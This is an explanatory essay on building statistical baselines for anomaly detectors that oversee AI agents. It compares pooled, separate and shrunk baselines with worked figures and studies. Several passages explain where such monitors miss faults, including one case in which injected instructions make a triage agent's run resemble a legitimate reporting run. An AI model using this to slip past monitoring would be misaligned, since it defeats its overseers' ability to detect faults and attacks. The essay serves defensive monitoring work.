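# Shared or separate baselines of normal behaviour for detecting anomalies in AI agents

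## What a baseline is and where the choice to share it arises

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, deciding at each step whether to call a tool (a search, a database query, a command on a computer) and what to do with the result. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, write code and check accounts, often with nobody watching. Anomaly detection is one way to oversee them. A detector compares each new piece of work with a baseline, which is a statistical description of earlier, normal work, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Most organisations run more than one agent or kind of task, so whoever builds the detector has to decide whether to pool all the earlier work into one baseline, keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, or combine the two approaches.

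### From a log to an alarm

Detection starts with records, and the unit is the run, which is one complete episode of an agent working on a task, including its tool calls and outputs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such records, which can include the agent's prompts and responses, the arguments it passed to each tool and the results, timings, costs, and messages to other agents.

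The builder then turns each run into features, such as the number of tool calls, the volume of data returned, the order in which the agent used its tools, or the time it took. Anyone with access to the model can also include its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer, as researchers in mechanistic anomaly detection do. How strict a baseline can be depends on the feature. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), separate runs of one agent on the same task tended to use the same sequence of tools but with different argument values. A baseline can therefore be strict about tool order but must allow more variation in argument values.

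An anomaly score measures how far a run lies from the baseline. The simplest is z = (x − m) / s, where x is the new run's value on some feature, m is the average over normal runs and s is their standard deviation. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, score an auditing agent this way. They leave the run under examination out of m and s so that an extreme value cannot inflate the figures it is compared with. A detector flags a run when its score exceeds the alarm threshold. Boston and colleagues mostly set the threshold at 2, which about 2.3% of normal runs would exceed if the values followed a bell curve. They set it at 3 for timings, because a few very slow runs are normal. If the values may not follow a bell curve, a builder can set aside some normal runs, called calibration runs, and choose a threshold that only a tolerable share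 of them exceeds.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) applied the whole procedure to two systems, an assistant for stock-market questions and another for research and writing. They computed 16 features per run and tried several detectors. One, support vector data description, trains only on normal runs. It fits the tightest boundary it can around them and classifies any run outside it as abnormal.

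Such a detector's false alarm rate is the share of normal runs it flags, and its missed alarm rate is the share of abnormal runs it doesn't flag. In the test by Pathak and colleagues, the boundary method missed 16 of 438 abnormal runs of the stock-market assistant and 2 of 86 of the writing assistant. The precision figures they report imply that it also flagged about 3% of the stock-market assistant's normal runs (9 of 271) and 24% of the writing assistant's (12 of 49), so the same method would be tolerable for the first assistant but a nuisance for the second. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed ones.

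The missed alarm rates are low partly because of how the runs were labelled. Pathak and colleagues counted a run as faulty if any agent or tool appeared in it more than once, and the most informative features were counts of tools and steps.

### What an alarm can and cannot tell

Overseers want this kind of detector because it doesn't need a list of faults drawn up in advance. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, argue that hand-written rules for agents take a lot of work and still leave gaps. They instead extract the usual orders of tool calls, and the conditions that go with them, from past normal runs. In one of their examples, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments breaks the usual order by picking the department before looking up the symptoms. A run can also follow a familiar order but violate the usual conditions, as when the agent sends a patient with foot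 pain to ear, nose and throat.

An unusual run is not necessarily harmful. A tool that maps "cough" to psychiatry may be bad at its job, or an attacker may have planted instructions in its output, and Liu and colleagues count both as sources of anomalies. Their system therefore flags a run for investigation without deciding whether it is harmful. Many flagged runs will be harmless, for instance because a customer asked for something new.

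Harmful runs can also look normal. The abnormal runs that Pathak and colleagues' detectors missed were mostly short ones in which the agent had gone to the wrong tool without looping or crashing, so every feature stayed within its normal range. Boston and colleagues planted errors in the documents given to their auditing agent and could not tell the resulting runs from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Their system was at an early stage and the documents were synthetic, so a better system might have done better. Still, a detector of this type cannot catch a fault that doesn't change the recorded features.

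Wang and colleagues note that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to what the task required. For example, whether forty tool calls in a run are abnormal depends on what the agent was supposed to be doing.

### Two agents and several ways of sharing

A company might run both a triage agent, which sorts incoming tickets and makes about three tool calls per run, and a reporting agent, which assembles long reports and makes about forty. This pair comes from the documentation of *agentnorm*, an open-source monitoring library. Under the labelling rule of Pathak and colleagues, practically every run of the reporting agent would count as faulty, because it can hardly make forty calls without using some tool twice.

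Full pooling learns one baseline from both agents' runs. Full separation learns a baseline for each agent from that agent's runs alone. Partial pooling also gives each agent its own baseline, but uses information from the other agent's runs, more so when the agent has little data of its own. How much the choice matters depends on two quantities. The within-task spread, σ, is the standard deviation of normal runs around their own task's average. The between-task spread, τ, is the standard deviation of the task averages around the overall average. Here the task averages are 3 and 40, so if both agents run equally often, the overall average is 21.5 and τ is 18.5.

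Choosing between shared and separate baselines involves at least four decisions, because the builder can share or separate the average, the spread, the alarm threshold and the model that produces the score, each independently of the rest. Suppose that σ is 1 call for the triage agent and 8 for the reporting agent, and that the threshold is 3 for both. The triage agent gets stuck during a run and makes 12 calls, four times the usual number. The reporting agent makes 58 calls in a run because the report is long, and nothing is wrong with that run.

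| What the two agents share | Score of the faulty triage run (12 calls) | Score of the normal reporting run (58 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither average nor spread | 9.00, flagged | 2.25, passes |
| The spread only | 1.58, passes | 3.16, flagged |
| Average and spread | −0.49, passes | 1.89, passes |

In the middle row, each agent has its own average, which many people would call having its own baseline, but both agents share one spread, and the detector gets both runs wrong. The shared spread of 5.7 calls (the square root of the mean of the two variances) is far too wide for the triage agent and too narrow for the reporting agent. In the bottom row, the spread grows to 19.4 calls because it also includes the difference between the two agents' averages, so hardly anything the triage agent does can stand out.

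The numbers for σ are invented, but unequal spreads are realistic. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports an average of 1.9 tool calls with a spread of 0.7 on easy tasks, and 3.0 with a spread of 2.4 on hard ones. (Each group mixes several tasks, so part of the 2.4 is difference between tasks.)

The threshold is a separate choice. All three rows use a threshold of 3, which is harmless only if both agents' scores have tails of similar shape. If the reporting agent occasionally produces an enormous but legitimate report, this threshold will give it more false alarms than the triage agent, even if its average and spread are estimated correctly.

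If the score model is a learned detector, such as the boundary method, the builder can train one detector on runs from all tasks or a separate detector for each task, though neither has a single average or spread to share. In either case, the builder can set one threshold or several.

### What counts as a group

The groups so far have been agents, but they could also be tasks, users, customers, domains such as finance or medicine, or versions of one agent before and after a change of model or instructions. A peer group is a set of agents, users or tasks that someone judges similar enough to share a baseline. Most detectors use separate baselines for one of these criteria and pool data across the others, often without any mention of the choice. Pathak and colleagues trained one detector per assistant, and the stock-market assistant's baseline combined data from 525 different user prompts,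 three language models and three styles of standing instruction.

There is seldom enough data for a separate baseline for every combination of agent, customer and version. Two agents, fifty customers and four versions make 400 baselines, so 10,000 recorded runs would give each an average of only 25.

Giving each task its own baseline removes τ but leaves σ unchanged, and σ can be large for agents. *AgentLens* (2026) found that the task and the software framework around the model together leave 54.31% of the variance in agents' running time unexplained. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's most expensive run of a coding problem generally costs about twice as much as its cheapest run of the same problem. For features like these, even a separate baseline for each task is wide.

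### Current guidance and products

Official guidance has begun to mention anomaly detection but does not specify whose behaviour counts as normal. The 2026 framework for agentic AI from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, lists anomaly detection alongside fixed alert thresholds and agents that monitor other agents. The framework also suggests human approval for atypical actions, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. That median could cover all deliveries or only those to the same district. Under a national median, an agent at a rural depot would often have to ask for approval because its routes are longer.

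AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, more clearly favours separating baselines by agent. In *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, it warns that a coding agent and an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents behave so differently that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections. It also recommends different features for different agents: outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commit rates and commands for a coding agent, and query volume and joins between tables for a data-analysis agent.

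AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data per agent and then using a rolling window, weekly for agents still under active development and monthly or longer for stable ones. According to the guidance, a baseline frozen at launch will eventually cause every day to be flagged as anomalous. But a reliable estimate needs enough runs, and in two weeks a triage agent may produce thousands while a reporting agent produces a dozen. A short window also lets slow deterioration enter the baseline along with legitimate change.

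AWS does share one thing between agents, the rule for setting the threshold. *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* proposes a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three, plus starting multiples such as three times the baseline rate of tool calls. Applied to calls per run, that multiple would put the threshold at 9 for the triage agent and 120 for the reporting agent. With the spreads assumed above, those thresholds are 6 and 10 standard deviations from the baseline, so the shared multiple is much more lenient for the reporting agent.

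AWS recommends CloudWatch, its general monitoring service, for this job. According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the service fits one model per metric and statistic on up to two weeks of data, retrains it as values change, and lets the user set the width of the normal band. Whether agents share a baseline depends on how the operator defines the metric. If a metric adds up the tool calls of both agents, they share a baseline, even if the operator didn't intend it.

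Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses whole sessions from logs and traces after the fact, so it does not slow the agent down. Lightweight statistical models pick out unusual sessions, a reasoning stage examines those and writes an explanation, and a last stage goes through individual tool calls. Each finding has a score from 0 to 1 for Google Cloud's confidence that the session contains a true anomaly. A separate detector handles known signs of attack, such as connections to addresses with a bad record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. The overview does not specify whether the statistical models learn what is normal for each agent, for each customer or for all of them together. This choice matters a good deal because the reasoning stage examines only the sessions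 those models flag.

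## How full pooling misses alarms and full separation invents them

The triage agent and the reporting agent are an extreme pair. Most organisations have many tasks that differ by smaller amounts, which a two-level normal model describes. In the model, task averages follow a bell curve with between-task spread τ. Each task's normal runs follow a bell curve around that task's average, with a within-task spread σ that is the same for every task. All tasks in the model run equally often.

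A run's distance from the overall average is then the sum of two independent parts, how far the run is from its task's average and how far that average is from the overall one. Their variances add, so a fully pooled baseline has a spread of √(σ² + τ²), while a task's own baseline has a spread of σ.

### What an overall false alarm rate of 1% can hide

Suppose σ = 1 and τ = 2, and the detector flags only unusually high values, with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. A task with its own perfectly known baseline therefore has a threshold 2.33 above its own average. Under full pooling, every task has the same threshold, 2.33 × √5 = 5.20 above the overall average.

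Suppose a fault adds 4 to a run's value. When each task has its own baseline, the detector flags 1% of normal runs and catches 95% of faulty runs in every task. Under pooling, both rates depend on where the task's average lies.

| Task's average, relative to the overall average | Normal runs flagged under pooling | Faulty runs caught under pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 below | practically none | practically none |
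| 2 below | practically none | 0.07% |
| Equal to it | practically none | 11.5% |
| 2 above | 0.07% | 79% |
| 4 above | 11.5% | 99.7% |
| All tasks together | 1% | 30% |

In the first row, a faulty run only reaches the pool's overall average, so it looks normal. In the fifth row, normal runs lie close to the threshold, and more than one in nine crosses it.

About 97% of the pooled detector's false alarms come from the 7.5% of tasks with the highest averages. Most tasks have practically no false alarms because the shared threshold is much too high for them. A team that tested the detector on a mixed batch of fresh normal runs would get the overall rate in the last row, which is the 1% it had asked for, and would probably conclude that the threshold was right. Counting false alarms separately for each task would reveal the problem without any faulty runs.

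### What five runs are worth

The 95% figure for separate baselines depends on the builder knowing each task's average and spread exactly. Suppose instead that the builder has five recorded runs per task, with average m and standard deviation s. The obvious threshold, m + 2.33s, then gives a false alarm rate of about 5% instead of the intended 1%.

One reason is that the average of five runs, m, typically misses the task's true average by σ/√5, or 0.45σ. The other is that s is only a rough estimate of σ and comes out too low in 59% of cases. Statisticians allow for both errors by dividing the new run's distance from m by s√(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of recorded runs. The result follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. For n = 5, the naive threshold corresponds to 2.33/√1.2 = 2.12 on this distribution, and 5% of the distribution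 lies above that point.

The 5% false alarm rate is again an average over tasks. For about one task in six, the five baseline runs are so unrepresentative that the actual rate exceeds 10%, and it stays that high until someone updates the baseline.

The t distribution also gives a corrected threshold. Its upper 1% begins at 3.75, so the threshold becomes m + 3.75 × √1.2 × s, or about 4.1 of the task's own standard deviations above its average. This brings false alarms back to 1%, but detection of the same fault falls from 91% with the naive threshold to about 55%. Twenty runs per task would solve most of this problem. The naive threshold would then give 1.8% false alarms, and the corrected one would catch about 90% of the faults.

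Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they compare one patient's test score with those of a few healthy volunteers, and the correction is easy to get wrong. Crawford and Garthwaite examined five methods based on the t distribution in *Single case research in neuropsychology*. Three of the methods were equivalent to one another and produced more false positives than the uncorrected z score.

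Most of the lost detection comes from estimating the spread separately for each task, which the builder can avoid while still keeping separate averages. If σ is the same for all tasks, the builder can estimate it by measuring each run's distance from its own task's average and combining the squared distances across tasks. Forty tasks with five runs each then give 160 degrees of freedom for the spread instead of four. With σ practically known, the threshold is m + 2.33 × √1.2 × σ.

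| Baseline (σ = 1, five runs per task, fault of 4) | False alarms | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Own average and own spread, naive threshold | 5% | 91% |
| Own average and own spread, corrected threshold | 1% | 55% |
| Own average, shared within-task spread | 1% | 91% |
| Full pooling, τ = 2 | 1% | 30% |
| Full pooling, τ = 0.3 | 1% | 93% |

The third row is the same kind of mixed design that failed for the triage and reporting agents, whose spreads were 1 and 8. It works here because all tasks in the model have the same σ.

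### The break-even rule

In the last row of the table, full pooling beats every kind of separate baseline. Both approaches put the centre of the baseline in the wrong place, and what matters is by how much. Pooling misplaces it by the distance between the task's average and the overall average, which has variance τ². Separation misplaces it by the error in the average of n runs, which has variance σ²/n. The new run's own scatter adds σ² in both cases. So if σ is known, the distance between a normal run and the baseline has variance σ² + τ² under pooling and σ² + σ²/n under separation. With both thresholds set for the same overall false alarm rate, the smaller variance gives the lower threshold and, for a fault of this size, the better detection. Full pooling therefore wins when

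τ² < σ²/n, or equivalently n < σ²/τ².

The rule also holds when the builder estimates the overall average from the same runs, for any number of tasks, as long as each task has n runs.

With τ = 0.3, σ²/τ² is 11.1. After five runs, the detection rate is 93% with pooling and 91% with a task's own average. The task's own average does better only from the twelfth run onwards, and even then the gain is small, because a perfect baseline would catch only 95%. With τ = 2 the ratio is 0.25, so a single earlier run of the task is a better guide than the average of all the other tasks.

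The two possible mistakes reduce detection by different amounts. With τ = 2, full pooling lowers detection by about 60 percentage points compared with separate averages and a shared spread. With τ = 0.3, separate averages lower it by about 2 points, provided that the spread is shared and each task has five runs. With one run per task, detection falls to 69%, a much larger loss. A builder who doesn't know τ but has a handful of runs per task should therefore lean towards separate averages. The error in each task's own average also shrinks as runs accumulate, while the errors from pooling persist on the same tasks however much data is collected.

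### Estimates of σ and τ for AI agents

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) fitted the same two-level model to agents that answer test questions, mostly with 64 attempts per question. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between questions, τ²/(τ² + σ²). On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. The corresponding values of σ²/τ² are 2.3 and 0.29, so by the break-even rule a question's own average becomes the better guide from the third attempt for GPT-4o and from the first for GPT-5.

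Versions of one agent can be compared in the same way. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations that differed in the model, the time allowed, the information given and other settings. About 54% of the variance in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same configuration. If the other 46% reflects differences between configurations, σ²/τ² is about 1.2, and a configuration's own average is more accurate than the pooled average from the second run onwards.

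Both results favour separation, but they concern how well agents performed, which most detectors don't record. Benchmark questions also differ a lot in difficulty. Fifty customers who use one triage agent for similar tickets may differ much less, so pooling them may stay sensible for longer. A builder has to estimate the ratio on the features the detector will use.

The variance of the observed averages overstates τ², because averages of a few runs differ from task to task even if the tasks are identical. That variance is τ² + σ²/n, so the builder should subtract σ²/n before applying the rule. For example, Mustahsan and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest questions fell from 0.428 with two attempts per question to 0.304 with 64. Separate averages are better once the observed averages have more than twice the variance that run-to-run noise alone would give them. With only three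 or four tasks, though, any estimate of τ is little better than a guess.

A separate baseline built from five runs can be far better than the pooled one and still be a poor estimate. *Biological variation of baseline serum cortisol concentration in healthy dogs, part 2* examines how many samples are needed to estimate one dog's normal level of cortisol, a stress hormone, to within 10% with 95% confidence. A dog's level varies by about 33% from sample to sample, measurement error included, so the estimate takes (1.96 × 33/10)², or 42 samples. Agents may need a similar number of runs. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, had an agent repeat each of 33 coding tasks ten times on each of two versions of the code. Among ten runs, the one that used the most input tokens (the units of text a model reads) typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that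 used the fewest. If the logarithms of the token counts follow a bell curve, that ratio implies a run-to-run spread of about 30%, and estimating a task's average to within 10% with the same confidence would take about 35 runs.

### The same ratio in blood tests

Clinical chemists have argued about this choice for half a century. A laboratory usually compares a patient's result with a population reference interval, the range that covers the central 95% of results from healthy people. This is full pooling, with people in place of tasks. The alternative is a personal interval around the patient's own usual level.

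In 1974, Eugene Harris introduced the index of individuality, a measure for choosing between them. It divides the variation within a person, including the laboratory's measurement error, by the variation between people, which is σ/τ in the notation used here. Population intervals are usually considered of little use when the index is below 0.6 and effective when it is above 1.4. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* confirms both cut-offs, but notes that veterinary guidance now inverts the fraction and uses 0.7 and 1.67, so readers have to check which formula a published index uses.

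The break-even number of runs is the square of the index, so it is 0.36 at the lower cut-off of 0.6 and 1.96 at the upper cut-off of 1.4. Even at the upper cut-off, two earlier samples would be enough to make a person's own average as good a baseline as the population's. The cut-offs make more sense as a measure of how much there is to gain from a personal baseline. The population interval is 94% wider than a perfectly known personal one at an index of 0.6, and only 23% wider at 1.4.

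The 1999 review *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* disputes the usual reading of the index. It argues that if a disease shifts everyone's level by the same amount and the doctor takes one sample, the index doesn't affect the share of people whom a population interval classifies as ill. The same holds in the two-level model. With a total variance of 5, the pooled detector catches 30% of the faults overall, whether σ is 1 and τ is 2 or σ is 2 and τ is 1. The index matters when the doctor repeats a suspicious test, because at a low index the second result will be close to the first and add no information.

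An obvious way to check an alarm is to rerun the agent on the flagged task. With σ = 1 and τ = 2, a pooled detector that has raised a false alarm will flag a second normal run of the same task about 38% of the time. With σ = 2 and τ = 1, it will do so about 3% of the time. A repeated alarm is therefore weak evidence of a fault if the tasks differ a lot and share a baseline.

Røys, Viste and colleagues (2025), in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*, compared population and personal intervals for nine substances in the blood of 30 healthy adults, who gave weekly samples for ten weeks. The personal intervals start from the population's and move towards the person's own average as results accumulate, which is a form of shrinkage. Both kinds should flag 5% of healthy results. With σ and τ estimated from hospital records, the population interval flagged 4.7%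 of the albumin results and the personal one 0.3%. For phosphate the figures were 5.4% and 3.7%, and for the hormone cortisone 7.1% and 3.9%. For one other hormone, the population interval flagged no results and the personal one flagged 5.5%.

The personal intervals achieved this although they were narrower. They also spread the flags more evenly across participants, whereas the population intervals kept flagging the same healthy people, whose usual levels were high or low, as the model predicts. Rates as low as 0.3% suggest that some personal intervals were still too wide, and Røys and colleagues suspect that hospital records contain more variation than their carefully timed samples. Every participant was healthy, so the comparison tests for false alarms but not for missed disease.

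Their estimates of variation also show how much the index depends on what is measured. It is 0.33 for creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, and 1.50 for the hormone 11-deoxycortisol. The same people should therefore have personal baselines for creatinine but could share one for 11-deoxycortisol nearly as well. An agent's features may differ just as much, and a builder can choose between shared and separate baselines for each feature.

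Several features together can also separate groups that overlap on each feature alone. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, followed blood counts in healthy adults for 20 years. On single measures, the variation within a patient was 30–70% of the variation between patients. But for a typical patient, only 2% of other patients had usual levels within that patient's own ranges on all nine measures. A pooled baseline may therefore accept many combinations of values that no single task produces, even if it looks tolerable on each feature.

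### When the bell curves fail

The percentages above depend on the tails of the bell curve, where real data fit it worst. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2006), a neuropsychology paper, reports simulations with skewed and heavy-tailed scores. A nominal error rate of 5% rose to as much as 14.31% for the plain z score and 9.96% for the t-based correction, which adjusts for small samples but not for scores that depart from the bell curve.

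Agents' token use is skewed in this way. If it has the run-to-run spread of 30% estimated above and its logarithm follows a bell curve, a nominal 1% threshold on the raw counts flags 2.6% of normal runs, even when the average and spread are known exactly. Working with logarithms corrects this excess but won't fix everything, because *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found runs of the same task that differed by a factor of up to 30, far more than a bell curve with that spread would produce. Setting the threshold from ranked scores avoids assuming a shape for the distribution, but it takes more runs.

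Discarding unusual runs doesn't solve the problem either. Before comparing averages, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped the 9.7% of trials that lay more than 50% from their group's median. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a monitoring team that trims legitimate runs from its baseline in the same way will get false alarms whenever such runs recur.

The assumption of equal spreads is just as doubtful. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the coding problems that used the most tokens on average also varied the most between runs. Suppose that half the tasks have a σ of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, and that a detector knows each task's average exactly but uses one pooled spread for all of them. A nominal 1% threshold then flags 4.1% of normal runs on the high-spread tasks and almost none on the others. If the spread grows in proportion to the average, taking logarithms helps here too, because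 it makes the spreads equal.

In the blood tests, Røys and colleagues' personal intervals for cortisol flagged 16.4% of healthy results when they took σ and τ from the study of the 30 volunteers instead of from hospital records. The population interval flagged 11.7%. They suspect that some people's cortisol varies more than others'. The volunteer study had excluded seven of its 14 men before the spreads of the rest looked equal, so the shared σ described the steadier half of the men.

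Finally, the model treats a fault as a fixed amount added to a run, but a fault can also make one task look like another. If an attacker's instructions lead the triage agent to compile a long report from customer records, the run may contain 40 tool calls. With the standard deviation of 1 call assumed earlier, that is 37 standard deviations above the triage agent's own average, but in the pool it looks like a typical reporting run. A more flexible pooled model could learn that normal runs cluster around 3 and 40 calls, and it would flag a run with 20. It would still miss the 40-call run unless its features showed which agent made the calls.

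## Shrinkage, the middle course

When a task has the break-even number of runs, n = σ²/τ², its own average and the overall average are equally good estimates of its true average. Their errors have different causes, so a mixture of the two is better than either. Partial pooling uses such a mixture, and statisticians call it shrinkage because it pulls each task's average towards the overall one.

### The weighted average

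Let m be the average of a task's n recorded runs and M the overall average. In the two-level model, the best estimate of the task's true average is

w × m + (1 − w) × M, with w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²).

Dividing the top and bottom of w by τ² gives w = n/(n + σ²/τ²). The overall average thus counts as much as σ²/τ² additional runs of the task. At the break-even point, n = σ²/τ², so both averages have a weight of one half.

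With σ = 1 and τ = 2, the overall average counts as much as a quarter of a run, so a task's own average has a weight of 0.80 after one run and 0.95 after five. If those five runs average 3 above the overall average, the estimate is 2.86 above it. With τ = 0.3, the overall average counts as much as 11 runs, and the task's own average after five runs has a weight of only 0.31.

### The threshold has to include the remaining doubt

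The estimate is still uncertain, with a variance of 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²). A new normal run differs from it because of this error and because of the run's own scatter, so the spread to use for the threshold is the predictive spread:

√(σ² + 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²)).

For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 predictive spreads above the estimate. The table uses the same case as before, with σ = 1, τ = 2 and a fault that adds 4. Its last column shows the false alarm rate if the builder shrinks the average correctly but leaves the threshold at 2.33σ above the estimate.

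| Recorded runs of the task | Weight on its own average | Predictive spread | Threshold above the estimate | Faults caught | False alarms with the threshold at 2.33σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 5.20 | 30% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.34 | 3.12 | 74% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 2.54 | 91% | 1.7% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 95% | 1% |

With no runs, the estimate is the overall average and the spread is √(σ² + τ²), which is full pooling. The 30% is an average over all tasks. For a task at the overall average, the figure is 11.5%, as calculated earlier.

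With shrinkage, a single run of a task raises detection from 30% to 74%. Most of that gain comes from having any data on the task, since using the task's own average with a shared spread would detect 69% after one run. After five runs, the two methods differ by at most half a percentage point.

Shrinkage helps most near the break-even point. With σ = τ = 1 and one run per task, full pooling and separate averages each catch 69% of the faults, while shrinkage catches 83%. With τ = 0.3 and five runs, pooling catches 93%, separate averages 91% and shrinkage 94%. If the model holds and the builder knows σ and τ, shrinkage never has a wider predictive spread than full pooling or separate averages, so on average it detects at least as many faults as either.

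The personal intervals that Røys and colleagues tested on blood samples use the same kind of calculation, so their results are some evidence that it can control false alarms on real data.

### A guarantee for the total

The formula for w assumes that task averages follow a bell curve. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, found that the case for shrinkage doesn't depend on this assumption. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula that is, in a particular sense, never worse than using separate averages.

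Suppose that there are k tasks with n runs each, that runs scatter around their task's average in a bell curve, and that σ is known. Measure a set of estimates by its total squared error, the sum over tasks of the squared distance between the estimate and the true average. If k is at least three, the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks the averages towards any value fixed in advance, has a lower expected total than the separate averages, whatever the true averages are. If the target is the overall average of the same data, k must be at least four. The estimate for each task is then

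M + (1 − (k − 3)(σ²/n)/S) × (m − M),

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the task averages and M. With only one or two tasks, no method improves on the separate averages for every possible set of true averages.

The result holds even for unrelated tasks, which surprised statisticians. But the averages of unrelated tasks usually lie far apart, so S is large and the formula hardly moves them. The gain is greatest when the true averages are all close to the target. If they all equal a target fixed in advance, the expected total squared error falls from k times σ²/n to twice σ²/n.

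*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the formula to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from each player's first 45 attempts. The weight on a player's own average was 0.21, so he would need about 170 attempts before his own record counted as much as the group's. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

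The exact guarantee doesn't cover everything a detector might record. *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* (Efron, 2023) reports that attempts to extend it to counts and other measures of error gave encouraging results for large samples, but no equally firm theorem for small ones.

### Squared error and alarms

A detector's users care about false and missed alarms, and squared error is only loosely related to these. Suppose σ = 1 and the threshold is 2.33 above the estimated average. Estimates that are 0.4 too low and 0.4 too high have the same squared error, but they affect alarms differently. The low estimate raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 2.7%. The high estimate lowers that rate to 0.3%, but it also reduces detection of a fault of size 4 from 95% to 90%.

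The James–Stein guarantee therefore does not imply fewer alarms of either kind for every set of tasks. The calculation in the table does carry over. If the two-level model is right, a better estimate of the average reduces the predictive spread, which lowers the threshold at a fixed overall false alarm rate and improves detection of a fault of this size. This holds on average over tasks, and individual tasks can still do badly.

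### The unusual but legitimate task

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* simulates shrinkage with ten true averages, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4, each measured once with a standard error of 1. Shrinking the measurements towards zero lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates for all nine ordinary cases, but it nearly doubled the squared error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

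In a detector, such a task would be an agent that does something different from the rest for good reasons. Suppose that most tasks are alike, with σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, that each has five recorded runs, and that one legitimate task averages 4 above the others. The weight on its own average is 0.56, so shrinkage puts its estimate 1.78 too low on average. The threshold is 2.45 above the estimate, which puts it only 0.67 above the task's true average, and the detector flags 26% of the task's normal runs. If the unusual task instead averages 4 below the others, the detector catches 41% of its faults of size 4, compared with 93% over the tasks that fit the model. More recorded runs would fix both problems.

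Efron and Morris propose a simple remedy called limited translation. The builder shrinks as usual but doesn't let any estimate move more than a set distance from the task's own average. With a limit of one standard error of that average, here 0.45, the high task's false alarm rate drops from 26% to 3.4%, and the low task's detection rate rises from 41% to 84%. The limit affects only about 13% of ordinary tasks.

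Limiting shrinkage also gives up little of the improvement in squared error. Efron and Morris note that when k cases are shrunk together, the expected squared error for a single unlucky case can be about k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage. With 18 baseball players, their limit reduced this worst case from 4.60 times to 1.52 times and kept 80% of the total reduction in squared error. One of the players was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who began the season at .400 and hit .346 for the rest of it. Full shrinkage predicted .294 for him. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a limit of one standard error raises that prediction to .334 and loses about 10% of the overall advantage.

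A limit on shrinkage applies equally to a task that is unusual and to one that has only had a few unusual runs. Thurman Munson's batting average was .178 at first and .316 afterwards, so stronger shrinkage gave a better estimate for him, and limiting it increased the largest single error in the data.

With thousands of tasks, a builder can also estimate the shape of the distribution of their averages instead of assuming a bell curve. Efron did this for 6,033 genes, most of which did not differ between cancer patients and healthy people. For a gene measured at 4 standard errors above zero, the James–Stein estimate was 0.90, while the estimate using the fitted shape was 2.56. Efron's method shrinks the many ordinary cases strongly and the few extreme ones much less. A platform with thousands of customers could use it, but a company with twenty tasks would have too few averages to estimate the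 tails well.

### Estimating τ from the tasks themselves

The James–Stein formula estimates the weight on the overall average without using τ. It uses S, the scatter of the task averages, which reflects both τ² and σ²/n. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the distribution of task averages serves as prior knowledge about each task, but the builder estimates that distribution from the same tasks. If the averages are closer together than noise alone would make them, the estimated weight exceeds 1. Efron and Morris then set it to 1, which is full pooling.

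Having to estimate τ adds little error when there are enough tasks. With ten tasks at the break-even point, the expected squared error is 20% higher than with a known τ, if the target is fixed in advance. But the estimate becomes very unreliable as the number of tasks falls. In the earlier example, with σ = 1, τ = 2 and five runs per task, the correct weight on a task's own average is 0.95. Subtracting the noise from the observed variance would give a weight between 0.92 and 0.97 in 95% of cases with forty tasks, but between 0.34 and 0.98 with four.

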